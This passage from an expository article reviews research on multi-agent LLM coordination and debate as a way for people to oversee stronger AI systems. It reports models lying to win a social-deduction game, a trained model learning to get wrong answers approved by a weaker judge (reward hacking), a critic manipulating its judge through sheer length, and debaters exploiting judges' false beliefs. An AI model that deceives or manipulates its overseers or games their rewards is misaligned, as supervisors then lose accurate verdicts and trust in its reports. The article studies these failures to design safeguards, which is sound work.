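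If true beliefs help but inferred ones don't, the debater needs better ways to find out what its opponent thinks, such as asking questions. If even true beliefs do no better than random ones, the debater may be unable to use them, or the persuadee may respond to the same arguments whatever it believes. Repeating the test with a persuadee like the rational bot, which only the right facts can persuade, would show which explanation is right.

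## Debates and joint work among several agents

Many systems put several language models into one discussion, either to debate a question or to divide a task. Each model then has to estimate the reasoning of several others instead of one, while those others estimate its reasoning and one another's.

### How many beliefs there are to track

In a group of *n* agents, each agent has *n* − 1 others to model. At order 2, it also has to estimate what each of those others believes about each of *their* *n* − 1 others, which makes (*n* − 1)² further estimates:

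| Agents | Order 1, each agent | Order 1, whole group | Order 2, each agent | Order 2, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 36 |
| 8 | 7 | 56 | 49 | 392 |

At order *k*, the whole group has *n*(*n* − 1)ᵏ estimates, each of which is a full opponent model. If each model lists five counterclaims, one agent in a group of eight has to maintain 35 firmness ratings at order 1 and another 245 at order 2. Current models answer fewer than half of carefully built second-order questions correctly, so most of those 245 ratings would be of little use. Larger groups also require more reading, because the number of messages read per round grows with the square of the number of agents when every agent reads every other agent's latest message (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*).

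An agent can skip much of this work. In a public debate, every agent receives the same speeches, so many of the second-order estimates are the same. An agent trying to change the outcome also only needs to model the agents that might still change their answers.

The estimates also go out of date faster. A single opponent revises its view after hearing the debater, who can then update its notes. When eight agents write at the same time, each agent's models of the other seven describe the previous round, and any of them may be wrong by the time the others read that agent's message. The agent may answer an objection that a third agent has already settled.

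Developers often build a group from copies of one model, which makes prediction look easier than it is. An agent that assumes the others reason as it does will usually be right about a copy, although the same assumption misled the negotiating models. Developers should therefore test predictions in a group of different models before concluding that an agent understands the others. Similarity also doesn't help when the agents need to do different things.

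### Why two agents that predict each other can collide

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied pairs of agents that reason about each other to different depths. They define the orders recursively. If *s* is the situation, *a* an action and *Q* the total reward the pair can expect to share, then an order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the scenery:

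*π*⁽⁰⁾(*s*) = argmax over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*)

An agent of order *k* predicts its partner's action *â* by assuming that the partner is of order *k* − 1, and then chooses the action that goes best with it:

*π*⁽ᵏ⁾(*s*) = argmax over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *â*, *a*), where *â* is the partner's *π*⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾(*s*)

The simplest of their tasks shows why depth can hurt. Two agents choose A or B at the same moment, 15 times in a row. Each gets 5 points if the choices differ and nothing if they match, so the highest possible score is 75. The agents cannot communicate, and in one version each sees only what its partner chose in the last round. Suppose both have just chosen A:

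- An order-0 agent sees that its partner chose A, so it switches to B.
- An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A.
- An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches to B.

Two order-1 agents both stay, and they keep failing the same way for the rest of the game. Two order-0 agents both switch, as do an order-0 agent and an order-2 agent when paired. One agent switches while the other stays only when their orders differ by exactly one. Mu and colleagues compare the failures to two cars that meet on a narrow road and swerve to the same side.

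They ran each pairing 30 times with Llama 3.3 70B. The other tasks were two games in which agents cross a small grid without blocking each other, and one in which they cook and deliver onion soup:

| Task | Orders differ by one | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choice game, last round visible (points, maximum 75) | 75 | 0 |
| Choice game, running totals visible (points, maximum 75) | 75 | 0 to 22 |
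| Wider grid (steps, limit 30) | 5.9 to 6.1 | 23.4 to 30.0 |
| Narrower grid (steps, limit 30) | 7.1 to 8.1 | 29.9 to 30.0 |
| Kitchen (steps, limit 100) | 43.8 to 51.0 | 83.5 to 100.0 |

### Estimating a partner's order

A new partner's theory-of-mind order is unknown, so Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent simulates three partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2. In each round, each simulated partner predicts the real partner's move. The agent chooses one prediction to act on, based on how often each simulated partner has been right. It then updates the three records with the real move.

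They tried two ways of picking. Follow-the-Leader always uses the imaginary partner with the fewest wrong predictions. Hedge picks at random but favours the better records, multiplying an imaginary partner's weight by 1/*e* (about 0.37) after each mistake:

*P*(order *k*) = *e*^(−mistakesₖ) / sum over all orders *j* of *e*^(−mistakesⱼ)

If the order-1 prediction has been right three times and the other two have each been wrong three times, the weights are 1, 0.05 and 0.05, and the agent acts on the order-1 prediction 91% of the time.

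In the choice game with only the last round visible, Follow-the-Leader scored the full 75 with partners of orders 0 and 2, and 70 with a partner of order 1, where it failed to score in one round. Hedge scored between 70 and 73.3. But two Follow-the-Leader agents scored 0 together. They started with the same assumption, received the same evidence and switched assumptions in the same round, so they matched in every round. Two Hedge agents averaged 68.2, because their random picks soon differed.

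### What carries over to debate

These tasks are all cooperative. Both agents receive the same reward, so each benefits when the other predicts it correctly. Debate opponents have no such common interest, and no agent in Mu and colleagues' experiments had to persuade anyone.

The collision applies most directly to speakers on the same side. Suppose two agents are defending the car-free centre together. Each expects the other to answer the obvious question about ambulances, so neither does. A line in both prompts assigning that question to one of them would fix this, whereas deeper reasoning about the partner would not reliably do so.

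Only part of the result applies between opponents. A debater can overestimate its opponent's depth of reasoning, as a player can in the K-level number game, and it will then answer objections nobody holds. For example, it may expect the opponent to foresee its survey of shoppers and attack the sampling method, so it spends half its speech defending the method. The opponent, which had never thought about sampling, repeats that shops will close. The debater has left that objection unanswered, and the opponent can now attack the sampling too.

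The effect may also be smaller in debates, because a debater usually has several acceptable replies. Mu and colleagues repeated the choice game with three options, so that two replies would suit any choice, and made the model's output more random. With the last round visible, mismatched pairs now scored between 40.5 and 66.0, and one of the matched pairings scored only 46.5. Estimating an opponent's order would also be harder in a debate, because there are few rounds and a speech rarely matches or contradicts a prediction as clearly as a choice between A and B.

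### Predicting a partner before acting

An agent may predict its partner's moves well and still ignore the prediction, as Llama 2 did in rock, paper, scissors. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 had the same problem and that a prompt reduced it. In one of their games, two players choose between football and ballet. If both choose football, one gets 10 points and the other 7, and if both choose ballet, the scores are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets any points. People often alternate between the two options.

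In a repeated game run by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 played against a program that alternated between two options. GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred, so it matched the program only half the time, and rewording the game made no difference. Yet when asked to predict the program's next move, it got the alternation right from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it predicted as an outside observer. When the prompt made GPT-4 predict the program's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate from round 5.

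Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play ten rounds of this game and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. Some played against plain GPT-4 and others against the version that predicted first. In the football-and-ballet game, people coordinated more often with the predicting version and scored more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation was slightly more common with the predicting version, but people's scores did not differ. People also mistook the predicting version for a human more often.

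Plain GPT-4 answered with a single token, so these comparisons do not separate the benefit of predicting the partner from that of reasoning at all before answering. A correct belief about a partner also need not make an agent cooperative. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma would betray it once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 betrayed the partner in every round, which earned it the most points.

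### Telling a whole group to consider the others

With ten agents, it's harder to turn predictions about the others into better results. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a game in which each agent names a number from 0 to 50 and the total has to equal a hidden number. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many players there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

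Suppose the hidden number is 83. If all ten agents say 8, the total is 80, and if all ten say 9, it is 90. A group of identical agents will go back and forth between these totals forever. To succeed, three agents must say 9 while seven say 8, so the group needs members that behave differently from one another.

Riedl compared a plain prompt, a prompt that gave each agent a character with a name, job and personality, and a prompt that added an instruction to the character. This last prompt told agents to think through "what others might guess", to consider what roles the others might be playing, and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group. With GPT-4.1 and 200 groups per prompt, the success rates did not differ significantly. Riedl also ran about 100 groups per prompt with each of four other models:

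| Model | Plain | Character | Character and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

The last two columns differ only in the instruction, and three of the four models did worse with it. Many of these differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that thinking about the others helped groups find the number.

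The instruction did change how the groups behaved. In the three larger models, more groups contained agents with consistently different habits, such as always guessing a little high. Riedl also measured how well any three agents' current guesses predict the group's next error:

*I*₃ = *I*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ ; next error)

Here *I* is mutual information, or how much knowing the guesses reduces uncertainty about the error. With GPT-4.1, after a correction for chance, the measure was about zero for the first two prompts and clearly positive with the instruction. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes this as steering the group out of a chaotic regime into a stable one, though a stable group can still be wrong. Riedl's analysis linked success to a combination of shared direction and differing contributions, with neither enough alone. The evidence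 that the instruction raised success through this combination fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). The prompt also told agents to complement the group, which is a hint about the solution and may have produced the distinct roles without any modelling of others.

Qwen3 reasons at length before answering, and sometimes it never stopped reasoning. One agent noted that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, concluded that no whole number was left, and went back to reread the instructions. It overlooked that the other agents' guesses had changed in the meantime. Some agents considered this but could not work out what the new guesses were. Riedl reduced the problem by adding an instruction to repeat the last guess if an agent caught itself reconsidering it more than once. A debating agent with seven opponents to model may need a similar limit.

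### When discussion beats a vote

In multi-agent debate, several model instances answer a question, read one another's answers and revise over a few rounds. The group's final answer is usually the one most agents give. Any improvement over a single model could therefore come from the discussion or just from the vote. If five agents each have a 60% chance of being right and make independent mistakes, a majority of them is right 68% of the time before any discussion.

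Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that the vote does essentially all the work. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the probability it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round the agent adds its peers' answers to its counts. If *pₜ* is the probability it gives the correct answer after round *t*, and its belief matches the average belief of its peers, then:

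*E*[*pₜ* | the state after round *t* − 1] = *pₜ*₋₁

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Suppose an agent has 6 counts for the correct answer and 4 for a wrong one, so *p* is 0.6, and it reads answers from four similar peers. On average 2.4 of them will be correct, so the expected new value of *p* is (6 + 2.4)/(10 + 4) = 0.6. In a particular debate all four might be correct, raising *p* to 0.71, or all four wrong, lowering it to 0.43, but these changes cancel out over many debates.

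Adding one better agent doesn't change much in this model. If one of five agents starts at 0.8 and the others at 0.6, all with ten counts, the better one falls to 0.743 in expectation and the others rise to 0.614. The group's average remains 0.64. It would rise if the agents that were right also had more counts, and so gave less weight to their peers.

The model's main weakness as an account of debate is that agents only count their peers' answers, so an argument can't persuade them by exposing a mistake. Hu and colleagues, also in 2025, reached a more favourable conclusion by modelling agents that infer an underlying concept from what the others write. If at least one response fits the true concept better than any false one, expected accuracy in the next round is higher than it would be without that response. Under further conditions, the debate beats a vote on the initial answers. The analysis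 assumes that the other agents can tell a good response from a bad one, but whether they can is much of what anyone would want to know about a debate.

Yoa and colleagues argue that the two results describe different situations. Discussion among similar agents with equal influence is neutral, while discussion that brings in a correct answer the group would otherwise lack can help. They built a system around this idea. A leader answers alone and asks for help only when the probabilities of the words in its answer show that it was unsure. One peer then challenges the answer, and if the leader is still unsure another supports it. They prove a minimum for the gain in accuracy over the leader alone:

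gain ≥ *P*(leader unsure) · *ρ* · *δ*

Here *ρ* is the chance that a consulted peer answers correctly when the leader is unsure, and *δ* is the improvement from a correct answer. If the leader is unsure on 30% of questions, *ρ* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.2, the gain is at least 3 percentage points. The proof assumes that *δ* is positive and that consultation does no harm when the peers are wrong, so it can show where discussion is worthwhile but not that discussion works. In the experiments, the system matched the performance of multi-agent methods while using about 1.3 times as much text as a single agent.

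Modeling the other agents could raise *δ*. An agent with the right answer might identify the step where a peer went wrong and address it. None of these proofs covers that case, and an agent with a wrong answer could use the same skill.

### Disagreement without a change of answer

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) examined whether debating models change their positions. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 survey questions on politics and society, which have no correct answers. In each turn, a model replied to a peer, rated its agreement with that peer's message, and restated its own answer. Qian varied the tone from turn to turn. A friendly instruction asked for common ground. An adversarial one told the model to look for weaknesses in every position, including its own, and to "Steelman the opposing view, then attack it," which means stating that view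 at its strongest before attacking it.

The tone had a large effect on how much the models said they agreed and very little on their answers. These are the results for two-member debates:

| Members | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, adversarial | Mild disagreement, adversarial | Turns with a changed answer, all tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 92.3% | 16.7% | 12.0% | 4.1% |
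| Three models from one family | 81.0% | 19.3% | 23.0% | 5.2% |
| Models from three developers | 70.7% | 9.7% | 43.7% | 4.8% |

Mixing models from different developers produced more disagreement but no more changes of answer. Members kept the same answer from the start of a debate to its end in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases.

Members rarely changed their answers partly because they already agreed so much at the start. In the mixed pairs, members changed their answer about one time in nine when their peer had mildly disagreed in its last message. To test whether stronger opposition would change more answers, Qian secretly told one member of a mixed pair to argue against the other's conclusion. The other member then changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

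A model seems less likely to change an answer once it has stated it. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the models in the mixed groups, gave its chosen option an average probability of 45.9% when it had seen only the question and 93.0% once its own answer was part of the discussion. In Choi and colleagues' terms, it behaved as if it had so many counts for its own answer that a few peers could hardly shift the total. Its reasons were less fixed, and after a peer's objection it usually went from completely to mostly agreeing with its earlier statement. A developer could have agents exchange reasons before any of them gives an answer, though Qian did not test this.

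The adversarial instruction resembles a theory-of-mind prompt because it makes a model write out the other side's case, but no one in the discussion has to hold that position. When asked, GPT-5.6 Terra and a model called Inkling both completely disagreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. Under the adversarial instruction, each argued for the opposite view, citing factors such as unequal job markets, and then refuted that argument. The exchange did correct some details (for example, Inkling withdrew its claim that university itself is a fundamental right), but most of the effort went into arguing against a view neither model held.

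Compare one of the rare changes of answer. Terra had said that homosexuality is "not a moral issue", because an orientation is not an act that needs approval. Inkling accepted that distinction, then pointed out that people who ask the survey question ordinarily mean relationships as well, so the answer might look like an evasion. Terra changed its answer to "morally acceptable". Inkling's reply started from the reason that Terra had actually given and added something Terra had left out. Qian suggests that such missing considerations are rare when all the agents have the same information, and recommends giving them different information or tools. One example can't show that replies of this kind work better in general, but a prompt can ask for them:

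> List the members whose answer differs from yours or who say they are unsure. For each, quote the latest reason they gave and note the round. Choose one member and reply to that member's reason. If somebody has already answered that reason, add a new point or move on. Do not answer an objection that no member has raised.

This also keeps the number of models to maintain small and shows which notes are old. It suits a closed group that has to reach a decision. A debater in front of an outside judge may still need to answer an objection that only the judge has.

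### Reading the other players in Blood on the Clocktower

Newer models can keep track of what several other players believe when a game gives them a reason to. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play *Blood on the Clocktower*, a party game in which a secret evil team tries to survive among good players. The evil players know one another, and their leader, the Demon, kills someone each night. Each day everyone votes on whom to execute, and the good team wins by executing the Demon. In each of the 386 ranked games, copies of one model made up the good team and copies of another the evil team.

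GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ranked first. Its rating was about 430 points above that of Claude Opus 4.6, which dates from February. On the Elo scale, which chess players also use, a gap of *D* points corresponds to this chance of winning:

*P*(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

For a gap of 430, that is about 92%.

In one game, Astra's Demon was pretending to be the Investigator, a good player who learns who may be evil. An evil teammate privately proposed that the Demon accuse it of being evil. The teammate's power didn't depend on staying alive, and it thought a good player who could identify dead players might confirm the accusation. The good team executed the teammate, the accusation was confirmed, and the Demon became the most trusted player. The plan depended on what the good players would believe about the Demon after seeing evidence that had not yet appeared.

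In another game, Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Opus 4.6. The good players had correctly identified the Demon, but one of the evil players would secretly take over the role if the Demon died. That player joined the calls for execution and proposed that, if the game continued afterwards, the group should next execute the player who claimed to be the Saint. Executing a real Saint makes the evil team win at once. The Saint, who was telling the truth, called the proposal a "fair deal" because they expected the Demon's death to end the game, a belief the evil player had exploited.

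Patel chose these games because they were impressive, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it. A rating also reflects everything that helps a model win, including knowing the rules and keeping a lie consistent for several days. Each team consisted of copies of one model, which may have helped them guess one another's plans. A high rating therefore doesn't show how accurately a model infers what players unlike itself are thinking. A developer could measure that by pausing the game each evening, asking each player privately whom it suspects, and comparing the answers with the other players' predictions.

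## Whether more persuasive debaters lead judges to the truth

A model that is good at predicting what others believe can use that skill to mislead them, as the evil players in *Blood on the Clocktower* did. The danger is greatest when a judge knows less than the debaters and depends on them to learn the truth. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) nevertheless proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Two copies of a system each answer a question, then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks a winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Developers would train the system on these verdicts, hoping that true answers win.

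The judge doesn't need to understand the whole question. Suppose a debater gives a false count of the primes below about a million. Its opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These must add up to the total, so at least one is false. The opponent picks a half with a false count, and the debater has to split it again. After 20 such steps, a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

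Most disputes don't divide so neatly, so the proposal rests on the assumption that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test, and they ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. Two players saw the image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels that the players revealed in turn. One player named the true digit and the other a false one. The judge recognized 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the players chose the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time, even though winning required beating every possible lie about an image.

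Most of the lies that worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest player could not show the judge the evidence against such a claim, such as a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

### Foreseeing the opponent and reading the judge

Suppose two debaters argue about whether shops' sales fell in the first year of a car-free trial. Sales rose slightly over the year but dropped in January, as they do every year. The debater defending the false answer plans to open with the January figure. If the truthful debater foresees this, it can present the January figures from earlier years in its first speech, and the judge can hear the other side respond to them during the rest of the debate. If both debaters foresee each other's case, neither gains much from a weak argument, and the judge hears better arguments.

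A debater can also model the judge. This can help the truthful side too, by showing it which facts that seem obvious to it need explaining. For example, if the judge doesn't know that trade always drops after Christmas, the January figure will look damning. The truthful debater can correct this only if it realizes that the judge doesn't know.

A lying debater gains more when the judge holds a false belief that a short speech cannot correct. Irving and colleagues worry about this because people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Predicting the opponent's arguments can help a lying debater too, by letting it choose the lie whose refutation the judge is least able to follow.

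### Which side gains more

Settling these arguments requires measuring how much a debater has improved at defending true answers compared with false ones, not just how persuasive it has become. Suppose its rating is *T* when it defends true answers and *F* when it defends false ones, on the Elo scale used to rank the models in *Blood on the Clocktower*. When it debates a copy of itself, the same formula, with *D* = *T* − *F*, gives the chance that the judge picks the true answer.

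Here are three invented ways for the debater to improve:

| | *T* | *F* | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1100 | 1000 | 64% |
| Both ratings rise by 150 | 1250 | 1150 | 64% |
| *T* rises by 200 and *F* by 100 | 1300 | 1100 | 76% |
| *T* rises by 100 and *F* by 200 | 1200 | 1200 | 50% |

The debater's average rating rises by 150 each time, so a developer who tracks only the average could not tell whether the debater informs the judge or reduces the judge to guessing.

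### When the debaters can read what the judge cannot

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) measured both ratings in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not. Each debater defended one of two answers to a question about the story, in three rounds of up to 150 words. A program marked the quotations that appeared in the text. For comparison, they also tested consultancy, in which a single model defends one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions the model.

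| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

To make debaters more persuasive, the researchers had them write up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one a judge would probably find most convincing. Across 20 debaters, the more persuasive ones had a larger advantage when they defended the correct answer, and their judges were more accurate. But judges of consultants became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

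The selection step is a simple way of modelling the judge, so tailoring arguments to the judge did not harm accuracy as long as an opponent could reply. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the debater with the correct answer had argued weakly, often with badly chosen quotations. That debater might have done better with a clearer idea of what the judge still needed to know.

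Training gave a similar result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate after debaters were trained to win, but no more accurate after consultants were trained to win.

The benefit shrinks when the judge can see everything the debaters see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate still beat consultancy, but on tasks without hidden information it was little better than letting the judge answer alone. It sometimes lowered accuracy, for instance when the judge was much weaker than the debaters. Khan and colleagues' judges could not read the story being debated, so much of their gain probably came from learning what was in it.

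### What debaters learn about a judge during training

A debater can learn a judge's weaknesses even if nobody asks it to model the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model's verdicts as the only reward for correctness. When it worked alone, the model learned to get wrong answers approved, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) describes a similar failure in models that train on their own verdicts without reference answers.

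The researchers then added a critic, a copy of the model that was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which may matter more because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop.

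In early runs, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge mistook for a strong case. A limit of 50 to 150 words per critique stopped this. The researchers think debate training probably teaches players to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict the players.

### Judges who already believe something

Khan and colleagues' judges had no opinion about the stories, whereas many real judges start with a false belief. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, examined such judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Across all conditions, 507 people took part, about half of whom began with a false general belief about their topic. In the main debate condition, each person chose a statement, read a debate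 between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again:

| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements with debate were statistically significant. The researchers calculated the votes from individual answers. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

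The gain from debate looks larger than it is, because people in that condition started below the 50% accuracy they would have reached by guessing. A debate that only left them guessing would have raised their accuracy by 8.7 points, a little over half of the 16.3 they gained. Debate still did better than consultancy, but 57.6% accuracy is a weak basis for supervising anything important.

Model judges gave mixed results. These had no assigned beliefs:

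| Judge | Correct before | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could correct few errors and could still lead them to switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

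When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4, the judge, to hold a false belief about the topic, it chose the correct statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. Every debate includes an argument for the judge's existing belief, and this judge seems to have accepted that argument. It may also have been following the instruction to stay in character, so the result is weaker evidence about beliefs that a model really holds.

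### When the debaters judge one another

A group of models does not need a separate judge if its members can recognize a better argument. Pecher tested this with four models ranging from 3 billion to 675 billion parameters. They answered 100 questions about common misconceptions, criticized one another's answers and revised their own over four rounds. Their scores rose and moved closer together. The group did not improve in this way when the critics sent irrelevant text or when each model revised alone.

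Groups of four identical models did not improve either. Pecher concludes that a group needs a variety of views to move towards the truth. But the mixed group also contained a very large model whose answers the smaller ones could adopt, so a difference in ability could explain some of its improvement.

Pecher then read the logs for ten of the questions. When a critic had supported the right answer, the model's revised answer was correct about 90% of the time, compared with 53% when the critic had not. This doesn't show that good criticism caused good revisions, because both the critic and the model would have been right anyway on an easy question.

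The models also sometimes agreed too early. A model that had started with the right answer often gave in to a wrong majority, even though the prompts told critics to look for flaws. In a few debates, Qwen3 Coder gradually convinced the whole group that another member, Mistral Large, was a Qwen3 Coder model, although the log labelled every speaker. Pecher takes this as a sign that the models' theory of mind is much weaker than people's.

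Panels of model judges in the October 2026 study showed the same weakness when all seven judges were copies of one model. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different assigned backgrounds, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Agreement among copies is therefore poor evidence that a debate has reached the truth.

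### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given language-model debaters a model of their opponent and then measured whether judges became more accurate. Han and colleagues measured whether the persuadee agreed with the claim, not whether the claim was true. Carro and colleagues described a judge to the debaters but used questions without a correct answer. In the October 2026 study, debaters were not told what the judges believed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had debaters list the flaws in their opponent's argument and the criticisms the opponent had made, which covers what the opponent has said but not what it will say next.

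The digit game comes closest. Its players searched ahead through each other's possible moves and tested the results on the actual judge, so they had nearly perfect models of both opponent and judge. The honest player usually won. But players could only reveal true pixels, whereas a debater can make things up.

Two findings give some reason to expect a small effect. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that removing the rebuttals from debates about code and logic puzzles made no measurable difference to the judge. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges did about as well with two consultants who never saw each other's arguments as with a debate. If judges learn little from rebuttals, better-aimed rebuttals may not help them. But the rebuttals in these studies may have been badly aimed, and an opponent model should correct that.

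An experiment could settle this with Khan and colleagues' stories, where the right answers are known and the judge can't look them up. It would need four main conditions:

| | No notes on the judge | Notes on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| No notes on the opponent | Ordinary debate | Judge model only |
| Notes on the opponent | Opponent model only | Both |

A debater that lacks notes on its opponent or judge would instead get notes on a different one, as in the five-condition test of persuasion. Each pair of debaters would argue every question twice, switching sides the second time. Further runs would give the notes only to the truthful side or only to the other side, to show which side gains more from them.

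The main result would be the judge's accuracy. The researchers should also report how much better debaters score with true answers than with false ones. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes such a measure, the agent score difference. If accuracy rose from 76% to 80%, the researchers would need about 1,700 independent debates per condition to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

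If notes on the opponent raised accuracy and notes on the judge lowered it, developers could encourage notes on the opponent and keep information about the judge away from debaters. If notes on the judge lowered accuracy only when one side had them, giving them to both sides would be enough to prevent the harm.

### Safeguards

Until someone runs such an experiment, developers have to rely on safeguards that each stop only some kinds of manipulation. The simplest is to tell the judge that a debater is an AI with an assigned side. The judge then won't mistake it for a neutral adviser, but this doesn't reveal which of its claims are false. Disclosing that the debaters have a profile of the judge might make the judge warier of both sides, including the truthful one.

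Disclosing a debater's private notes to its opponent would do more. In the dispute about takings, the truthful side would read that the other was counting on the judge not knowing about January. Irving and colleagues suggest a stronger version, in which each debater can see the other's internal computations from earlier turns. They expect this to make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Written notes are less reliable, because a debater that knows its opponent reads them may leave out its real plan.

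Verified quotations stop a debater from inventing evidence, as BEDA's homeowner did about the painting, but a debater can still choose genuine evidence that misleads, such as the January figure in the takings debate. Word limits stop a debater from winning just by saying more, an advantage that accounts for much of AI's lead over expert human persuaders. But they also cut short honest explanations, which Kenton and colleagues count as a real drawback of their 2026 method.

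Using several randomly chosen judges makes it harder for a debater to tailor a speech to one judge's blind spots. It doesn't protect against a misconception that most of the judges share, and it helps little if they are copies of one model.

Developers can also discard verdicts that the judge is unsure about. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, argue that debate can remain useful for questions it cannot settle if judges know when to be unsure. In the October 2026 study, keeping only human verdicts with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but left just 27.6% of the verdicts. The filter fails if a speaker makes the judge confident without making the judge right, as consultancy did in that study.

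Elasky and colleagues propose that, before using a debate system, developers test whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Debate helped in the three pairs of models that met both conditions and made no difference in the two that met neither. Five pairs is a small sample, and the test requires questions whose answers the developers already know. A judge that verifies claims about code, where a single failing input exposes a mistake, may still accept a confident claim about traffic without checking it.
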